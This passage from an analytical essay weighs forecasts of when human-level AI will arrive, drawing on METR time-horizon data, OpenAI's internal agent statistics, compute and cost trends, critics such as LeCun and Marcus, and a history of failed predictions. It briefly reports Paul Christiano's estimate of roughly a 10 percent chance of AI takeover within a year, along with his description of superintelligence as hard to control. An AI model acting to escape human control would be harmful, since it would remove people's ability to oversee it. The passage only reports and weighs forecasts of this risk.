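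Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Even if the graph is right, the fact that one new method arrived in time doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Scores on a benchmark can also rise steadily even if the benchmark doesn't represent the work that forecasters care about. In an earlier post, *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised METR for carefully assembling its software problems, but objected that METR had claimed far more in its blog and tweets than the study supported.

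Another kind of evidence appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It kept only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) extended OpenAI's figures in November.

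In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated from these charts that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He compared these horizons with estimates based on the ECI, on which a rise of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Those estimates were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times too long. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too long.

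Forecasters expected some of this gap. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and METR knew that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* had also said benchmark times and real ones could differ greatly. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a tenfold correction leaves a gap of about 3.3 times.

A constant gap doesn't move the date very far either. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months if each takes four. Naam's case therefore depends mainly on his claim that the gap is growing.

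OpenAI's November figures support this at 80 percent success, but much less clearly at 50 percent. The first two rows below show the share of tasks that agents completed without help, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The other rows are rough estimates made by treating the two groups as tasks of three and six hours and fitting METR's type of curve to them.

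| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace forecasters assume. The 80 percent horizon took more than a year and a half to double. The second result is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but it is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The two rates probably differ because agents got better at long tasks but still failed some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request. Benchmark designers remove unclear tasks, so these failures would not appear in benchmark results.

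The mix of tasks may also have changed. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of requests to write code for running and serving models. If researchers split their requests equally between the two, the average would be 52 percent. If they came to trust the agents and three-quarters of their requests were for code to run and serve models, the average would fall to 39 percent without any model getting worse. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate, so its figures could understate how fast the agents are improving.

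They could also overstate what agents do alone. In the September data, a person had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The AI Futures Project had stopped relying on time horizons by August, so Naam's comparison weakens its November forecast less than it weakens *AI 2027*. The November forecast still depends on METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, an estimate of 1.4 means that AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times for an estimate of 1.9.

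Agents can still be very useful with an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, since a researcher can check the result and try again. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power. These answers are opinions, but people probably wouldn't value agents so highly if the agents mostly wasted their time.

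### Chips, power, money and data

AI capability has grown as companies used more resources of every kind, so progress could slow when they can no longer do so. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that computing power historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons did before 2024. Even threefold annual growth would require 243 times as much computing power after five years. Companies can't meet a sudden shortage just by paying more, because chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build.

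According to the same post, continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If general AI hasn't arrived by then, progress would have to come from slower gains in efficiency. This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend today's trend into the 2030s, but less so for a forecast for 2027 or 2028, which needs only another year or two of the same growth.

Growth in the computing power used for training by trial and error could slow sooner. This training began as a small part of companies' computing budgets, so they could expand it much faster than the total. Suppose it uses 1 percent of a budget that triples each year. Raising its share to 10 percent within a year makes it 30 times as large, and raising it to 50 percent the next year makes it another 15 times as large. After that, its share can at most double, so it soon grows only as fast as the total budget. *METR Time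 Horizons* predicted that this would slow progress in 2026 or 2027. Even so, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave time horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old pace of doubling every seven months.

So far, AI companies have been able to pay for more computing power out of fast-growing revenue. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. That shift would raise the combined growth rate even if neither company sped up. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep its pace once it makes up most of the total and has little market share left to take.

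Running the models costs money too. Ord has argued that recent gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer on each problem. A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for the extra computing every time someone uses the model. If each further gain needs ten times as much computing per task, a task that costs $1 today will cost $1,000 after three gains. *METR Time Horizons* says that if Ord is right, progress would soon return to its pre-2024 pace. It also mentions a response to Ord by Ryan Greenblatt.

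OpenAI's spending shows how quickly these costs can rise. At the prices it charges customers, the median researcher's agents used $1,500 of computing a day in September and $2,400 in October. The October figure would pay about two experts for a day at the hourly rate METR assumed for the NanoGPT speedrun. If spending kept rising by 60 percent a month, it would pass $600,000 a day for each researcher within a year. OpenAI can't sustain that growth, so it will have to find cheaper ways to run its agents or slow the growth in their use. But high spending is only weak evidence that the gains are about to stop, because OpenAI's researchers chose to use this much, and a task that is too expensive this year may become affordable if the price of a given level of performance falls.

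The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. Both could be right if the extra money went to other things, such as running agents. Some of the acceleration would then end when the spending levelled off.

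Recent evidence goes against an early limit from training data. If developers had run out of useful text, pretraining would probably have stayed on its plateau. OpenAI says its pretraining scores instead improved steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly because of automation. That explanation gives less support to the view that AI is already driving most of the progress.

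Companies or governments may also restrict inputs on purpose. When OpenAI tightened its security rules for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, the computing power it allocated to training and experiments with that class of model fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company down without a limit on its total computing power.

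### The shape of AI 2027's curve

*AI 2027* gave a lot of weight to curves on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that using such a curve assumes the conclusion. The table shows why, using a curve that starts at a horizon of 16 hours and takes four months to double the first time.

| Each doubling takes | Months to 1 working year | Months to 1,000 working years |
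|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 | 33 |
| the same time | 28 | 68 |
| 10% more time than the last | 38 | 162 |

On the first curve, a milestone a thousand times as demanding is only a year further away, and the forecast would likewise move by only a year if today's horizon were a thousandth as long. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10 percent and very little on the data. A few years of noisy measurements can't reliably distinguish the three rows, as Zvi implies in *Quickly, There's No Time* when he warns that small changes in acceleration can dramatically change when things happen.

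The defence offered for this shape was that an AI that could do every coding task people can do, however long, would have no finite time horizon, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This is a fair argument about where the curve ends up, but it doesn't establish that the bend has already begun, or how sharp it is.

GPT-5 provided an early test of *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential line in August 2025. In the discussion on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted that METR had measured GPT-5's 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, whereas the line showed four hours by the end of the year. The commenter called this strong evidence against the model and couldn't see how an eightfold rise would come in 2025. It didn't, so the line was too fast for that year. But the GPT-5 result turned out to be little guide to the following spring. In March 2026 METR measured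 3.1 hours for Mythos, more than seven times GPT-5's figure, though on a revised set of tasks.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65 percent of the pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 75 percent gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the transition further unless AI's help with research made up the difference.

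The scenario's forecast pace was too fast, which made its dates about a year too early. That is a good record for a forecast many people thought absurd, but most of the faster-than-exponential growth in the scenario was still to come when its authors graded it.

### What language models may lack

Other critics think that language models won't reach human intelligence however much companies spend. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers regard the approach as a dead end and want new architectures. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. He thinks that human-level intelligence requires a model of how the physical world behaves, and that a system can't learn this well enough from text.

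LeCun has also argued that a system that writes one word at a time accumulates errors. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the system can't recover, the chance that an answer of n words is right is

(1 − e)^n

If each word has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37 percent chance of being free of errors, and a 10,000-word answer has a chance of about 0.005 percent. If no other factors mattered, long tasks would remain out of reach for AI.

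They haven't, as the growth in time horizons shows. One reason is that e isn't fixed, and cutting it tenfold lets a system write about ten times as much at the same success rate. Agents can also correct their mistakes. They run a program, see that it fails and fix it, and in the Riemann proof Lean rejected any step that didn't follow. The formula holds for a system that can't check its own work, but developers no longer build agents that way. Results in mathematics and coding don't test LeCun's claim about the physical world.

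After Anthropic announced Mythos, Marcus wrote that "50% is a low bar", that nobody had data for 95 or 99 percent success, and that the techniques probably work best in coding and mathematics, where computers can formally verify answers. He saw no evidence that Mythos was an important step towards broad superintelligence.

The first of these points has held up well. If METR's curve for Mythos also applies at high success rates, a horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent success shrinks to about half an hour at 95 percent and four minutes at 99 percent. Many jobs need success rates that high. However, about seven doublings would turn four minutes into a working day, and they would take a little over two years if the 99 percent horizon grew as fast as the others. OpenAI's data give reason to doubt that it would, because they show the horizon rising much more slowly at 80 percent success than at 50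 percent.

The evidence for his point about coding and mathematics is mixed. The Riemann proof, the most impressive result of 2026, was in mathematics and used formal verification throughout. But agents at OpenAI did poorly at some kinds of coding and fairly well at communication (69 percent) and analysis (58 percent), which are harder to verify. AI also beat expert debaters at persuading strangers, where no computer can check the answer.

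Marcus describes formal verification as "good old symbolic AI", the rule-based tradition that he wants developers to combine with language models. He may mean only that language models need such help, but developers already provide it, so this claim no longer implies that progress will stop. He may instead mean that no system built around a language model can reach general intelligence. The evidence from 2026 supports that stronger claim less than he might have hoped, but doesn't refute it. The claim would be easier to judge if he and LeCun named a task that such systems will still be unable to do by a given date.

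### Slowdowns that did not come

Several people who looked carefully at the data expected less progress than followed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August 2025. Instead, he found no very large jumps and a doubling time of about 135 days that year, compared with about 185 in 2024. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

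*METR Time Horizons* then predicted a return to a slower pace. One reader of the post thought the 80 percent horizons had already returned to their old slope, and another reported that some METR staff suspected measurement noise in the latest 50 percent figures. By November, the reported doubling time was still 3.6 months. The prediction also covered 2027, so it could still come true.

Around the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's chief scientist also called progress surprisingly slow, though he promised large leaps ahead. The company's pretraining scores then improved sharply.

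These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next announcement of a plateau, especially one based on a single disappointing model. They are much weaker evidence about whether growth will continue for years, because many such predictions can fail before an exponential finally ends. Greenblatt's eight hours also came later than he had thought possible, so the errors haven't all been in one direction.

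METR found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months. This is more direct evidence, since METR looked at the inputs themselves, but METR is not confident in the finding, and Zvi quotes its warning that it may be missing important bottlenecks. The finding covers one company until about October 2027, so it somewhat supports forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in that year but does not apply to 2028.

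OpenAI expects bottlenecks. It says that as agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks will take up more of its researchers' effort and determine how fast the work goes, and computing power may also matter more. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced in August 2026.

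## Forecasts of the date, past and present

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. But AI has often done well on particular tests sooner than forecasters expected. A forecast of 2027 or 2050 could therefore be too early or too late.

### Dates that came too soon

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. The theorem took about as long, if we count the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996. Most theories in psychology still aren't written as programs.

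In 1965 Simon made a much broader prediction, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI*. More than a third of them put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date that far off is close enough to interest people, but the forecaster won't have to answer for it soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters choose a date just before their own deaths. They also reported that experts' predictions resembled non-experts', but Katja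 Grace, who studies AI forecasts, later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed.

The American public has also been wrong, by predicting too early a date. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey of Americans whose combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. The term meant machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. In Toby Walsh's study from the same year, readers of a news article gave a 50 percent chance by 2039, and experts gave the same chance by 2061, a date that can't be checked yet.

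Musk has given at least four dates, which Mehta lists. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform humans at everything in about 2030 to 2040. In 2024 he said it would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and in September he said AI would surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028.

Mehta describes these dates as moving closer, and they did between 2017 and 2024. Since then, the date has moved about a year later with each new forecast, staying one to two years away. The last change isn't purely a delay, because surpassing humans in every field is harder than being smarter than one person. "Smarter" is vague, but the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects in 2025, so on most readings the prediction for that year failed.

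| Made | By | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | Happened in 1997 |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer proves an important new theorem within ten years | Happened in 1996, if the Robbins conjecture counts |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines can do any human work within twenty years | Has not happened |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Has not happened |
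| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | Did not happen by 1978 |
| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | General AI in 2029 | Open |
| 2018 | American public | 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026 | Has not happened |
| 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen, on most readings |

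### Dates that came too late

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. One question was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of the result it achieved in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. The institute listed this as the most striking of several surprises, though events with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen.

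*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, about a year later. An early success doesn't contradict the forecast, but if the experts had spread the 60 percent evenly over the years, they would have put the chance at about 4 percent in any one year.

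The panel's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert expected the longest 80 percent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. Experts gave an eight-hour horizon a 50 percent chance by 2030, and superforecasters gave it the same chance by 2028. If horizons double every four months, a horizon of 3.1 hours in March would reach eight hours by about September 2026.

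Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress, too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, though its author didn't think this should change the views of forecasters as a group by much.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. When Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo first graded the scenario, they found that actual progress was about 65 percent of its pace. The scenario was never the whole group's best guess, however. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for general AI was 2031.

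In recent years, AI has tended to achieve specific feats, such as olympiad gold, earlier than forecast, while forecasts of general intelligence have been too early for decades. One explanation for both errors is that people assume a feat requires general intelligence, as Douglas Hofstadter did with chess, so they expect it late. When a machine achieves it by narrower means, observers conclude that general intelligence must be close. If this is right, the Riemann proof should make us raise our estimates a lot for mathematics but only a little for nursing.

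### Does the sceptics' record count against them?

A common argument for early dates is that sceptics were wrong when they said machines would never write poetry or beat a chess master, so people who doubt the singularity will be wrong too. This argument has some force, but less than it seems.

The argument that AI sceptics keep being proved wrong relies partly on selective memory. Ada Lovelace and Geoffrey Jefferson made weaker claims than people remember, and Hubert Dreyfus never predicted that computers would always lose at chess. People who make this argument seldom mention that Herbert Simon forecast machines able to do any human work by 1985, or that Marvin Minsky forecast human-level intelligence by 1978. Sceptics can also be selective, listing the failed forecasts and leaving out Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov.

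Even a complete list would be misleading, because events can disprove a claim that machines will *never* do something but can't confirm it. Suppose that sceptics make 100 such claims, of which 80 are true. After fifty years, machines have done ten of the other twenty things. The record now contains ten failed claims and no confirmed ones, although 80 of the 100 are true.

Vague claims make this worse. If a sceptic says that machines will never be "truly" creative, supporters can record the claim as refuted whenever a machine writes a good poem, while the sceptic can reply that none of the poems is truly creative.

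A run of failed forecasts doesn't prove that the next date is wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, every forecast for an earlier year will have failed. But the failures show that forecasters were overconfident, because Simon and Minsky gave dates with little sign of doubt and missed them by decades.

Sceptical forecasts are easier to check when they give a date, and those that do have a reasonable record. Hofstadter's prediction that computers would not soon write beautiful music held for well over a decade. Sceptics were also right to reject Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do all human work within twenty years.

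The mistaken forecasts about creativity also involved different obstacles from the ones that matter now. Hofstadter thought AI was held back by a lack of human-like emotions, and Angus Fletcher by a lack of causal reasoning. Sceptics of the 2027 date mostly point to slow clinical trials, a shortage of robots, or tasks that computers can't grade. Fletcher's mistake about fairytales is therefore not evidence about how long it takes to learn a drug's effects over five years.

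The sceptics' record is a reason to be cautious about claims that a machine can't do something without some human quality, since machines have several times managed without it. That makes it more likely that AI will eventually surpass people in most fields. But the record is little help in predicting the year, which optimists have predicted badly.

### Current forecasts

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction but wished it were more precise. The paper worded the prediction more strictly and put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. Tao Lin, also of Anthropic, and Alex Turner,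 formerly of Google DeepMind, have given personal forecasts between late 2027 and spring 2028.

Paul Christiano's forecast has had the most influence since METR's report. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the American government's AI institute. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in a November 2026 interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he means systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He separately put the risk of AI taking over within the year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

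BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a lecture in which he argued from recent trends. He said that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power, but thought the much greater investment in it could make up for that. He also saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

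Mathematics is a doubtful guide here, because computers can't check a research plan the way they check a proof. In his lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano said that any number for the takeover risk is someone's subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable events to consult.

Surveys give much later dates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals about two milestones. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", is AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labour", is the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

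The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a third definition, which required a general AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed.

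Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has one question about a "weakly general" AI that passes a handful of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Another is about a stronger system that can also assemble a model car. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that sites like this cover few questions and that an answer can depend on how the rules are worded.

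| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Sept 2026 | AI "beats all fields", undefined | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | None stated |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Nobel-level ability in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None stated |
| Lin | about Sept 2026 | Broadly superhuman AI | About the end of 2027 | None stated |
| Turner | Oct 2026 | Superintelligence | Could be 12–18 months away | None stated |
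| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 by Nov 2027 | Developers don't slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI: all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, weaker test | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median Aug 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, stronger test | July 2026 | General AI, including some robotics | Median Oct 2032 | None |
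| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Non-physical work in every occupation | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Non-physical work in every occupation | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2023 | Every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, occupations | 2023 | Every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

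The panel's dates assume that the milestone will come before 2100, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. If it does come before 2100, the experts put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives 20, 40 and 60 percent, so the unconditional chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

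The early forecasts come with conditions that can keep them from being scored as failures. Christiano's one-in-three estimate, for example, no longer applies if companies or governments slow AI down. Conditional questions are also hard for AI systems to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, these systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

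### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report of 5 November prompted a series of forecasts with earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues published theirs five days later. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion. He separated the two because the report shows AI helping with research much more than he had expected, which brings full automation closer. The report is less direct evidence on whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that monumental changes might come within months rather than years.

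These revisions aren't independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on theirs, Davidson was responding to the same report, and Häggström gives Christiano's interview as a further reason for changing his mind. If the report overestimates how much AI contributed at Anthropic, most of the revisions share that error. None of them could have drawn on the Riemann proof, which Levent Alpöge announced later, on 20 November.

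A year earlier, the same forecasters had been moving their dates later. Lifland's median for general AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. One of his reasons was METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably need a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. These reversals suggest that the forecasters respond to evidence and weren't simply looking for early dates. But a forecast that moves four years later and then several years earlier within twenty months is not accurate to a year.

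Zvi thinks that many people had failed to take AI companies' statements seriously and were correcting for that. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli revised his view twice, first in an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings and then in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), which withdrew much of that support two days after the Riemann announcement. He had explained METR's figure by supposing that AI made each Anthropic researcher about seven times as fast. He then worked out that a company in that position would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models, which he did not believe. From what OpenAI's staff said they would give up to keep their agents, he calculated a speed-up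 of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.1 times for overall progress.

That calculation probably overcorrects and gives too low a figure. OpenAI's question compared its best agents with an older model, GPT-5.2, so it left out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. It also concerned a different company. Tadepalli himself thinks the true figure is somewhat higher.

His better objection concerns the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. Any company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli uses, doubling the growth rate of that supply would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. The extra chips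 would still result partly from AI's help, but a company can't keep doubling its rate of spending for long.

### Why some say 2027 and others 2050

Part of the gap comes from comparing different statistics. Christiano's "2027" is a one in three chance, with his median later, whereas the expert panel's "2050" is a median. Compared at the same date, the forecasts are closer than the headlines suggest but still far apart. For the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI, while AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance of machines that can do every task.

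**Definitions** account for some of the rest, as AI Impacts' survey shows most clearly. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet the median date for occupations is 69 years later. No consistent picture of the future fits both dates, so the wording must have prompted the researchers surveyed to imagine different things, perhaps a list of separate skills for tasks and a surgeon or a plumber for occupations.

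Physical work is probably one reason why Metaculus's stronger test is forecast to be met four years after its weaker one, but it matters less than one might expect. The expert panel's definition leaves out physical work, as TED-AI does, and the panel's median is still 2050. In one respect the panel set a lower standard than Lifland and colleagues, since it asked only for AI better than the 90th-percentile professional, while TED-AI has to outdo the top experts. The panel also added conditions about price, sale and agreement among its members, which might delay the date by a few years but can't plausibly delay it by two decades.

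The remaining question is **the strength of the feedback**, which is probably the largest real disagreement. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that surpasses human researchers to learn everything else soon afterwards. Tadepalli points out that people who forecast later dates usually deny this step. They think AI will still need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect however good the researcher is. METR's report covers AI research at one company and provides no evidence about that step, so a person who believed in October that progress would stall between SAR and TED-AI had no reason to believe otherwise in December.

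Epoch AI's review found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also predicted higher benchmark scores, but it pointed out that the two needn't go together. Some forecasters expect scores to rise sharply but still give a late date because they think the scores are a poor measure of useful ability, so fast progress on benchmarks in 2027 won't persuade them to give an earlier one.

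The date of a survey matters because the field is moving so quickly. AI Impacts' survey dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and its median date for AI being able to do every task was already 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The expert panel answered six months before METR's report and the Riemann proof. It would probably give earlier dates now, but how much earlier is hard to say, because panels tend to revise their forecasts slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the same experts raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by only 0.2 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

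Forecasts also depend on who makes them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The study gives no median date. Only two of the researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

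The interviewees explained this split in several ways. Company researchers said that they had watched objections to AI fail one after another. Academics remembered decades of broken promises, and one doctoral student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. The study is therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

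Company leaders have a financial reason to name early dates, because investors will pay more for a company that may be about to automate all office work. Musk runs an AI developer, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. But some of the earliest forecasts are harder to explain as salesmanship, because they come with requests that would hurt the companies. People Matters reports that Lin wants AI research slowed to about a quarter of its present pace, and Christiano wants a pause on new algorithms until the companies can protect them from theft.

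The nonprofit forecasters have no such stake, but they aren't detached observers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of people who know one another well. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and one co-author of its report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Agreement within the circle deserves less weight because its members read the same documents and talk to the same people, though this doesn't show that the report is wrong.

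The superforecasters are a useful check because the institute chose them for their past accuracy, not for any connection with AI. They expect general AI slightly sooner than the experts do, and an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner, which counts against the idea that early dates come only from people with a financial interest in AI. Their median date for general AI is still two decades after 2027. They also gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning olympiad gold, lower than the experts did, so their skill on ordinary questions hasn't always carried over to AI.
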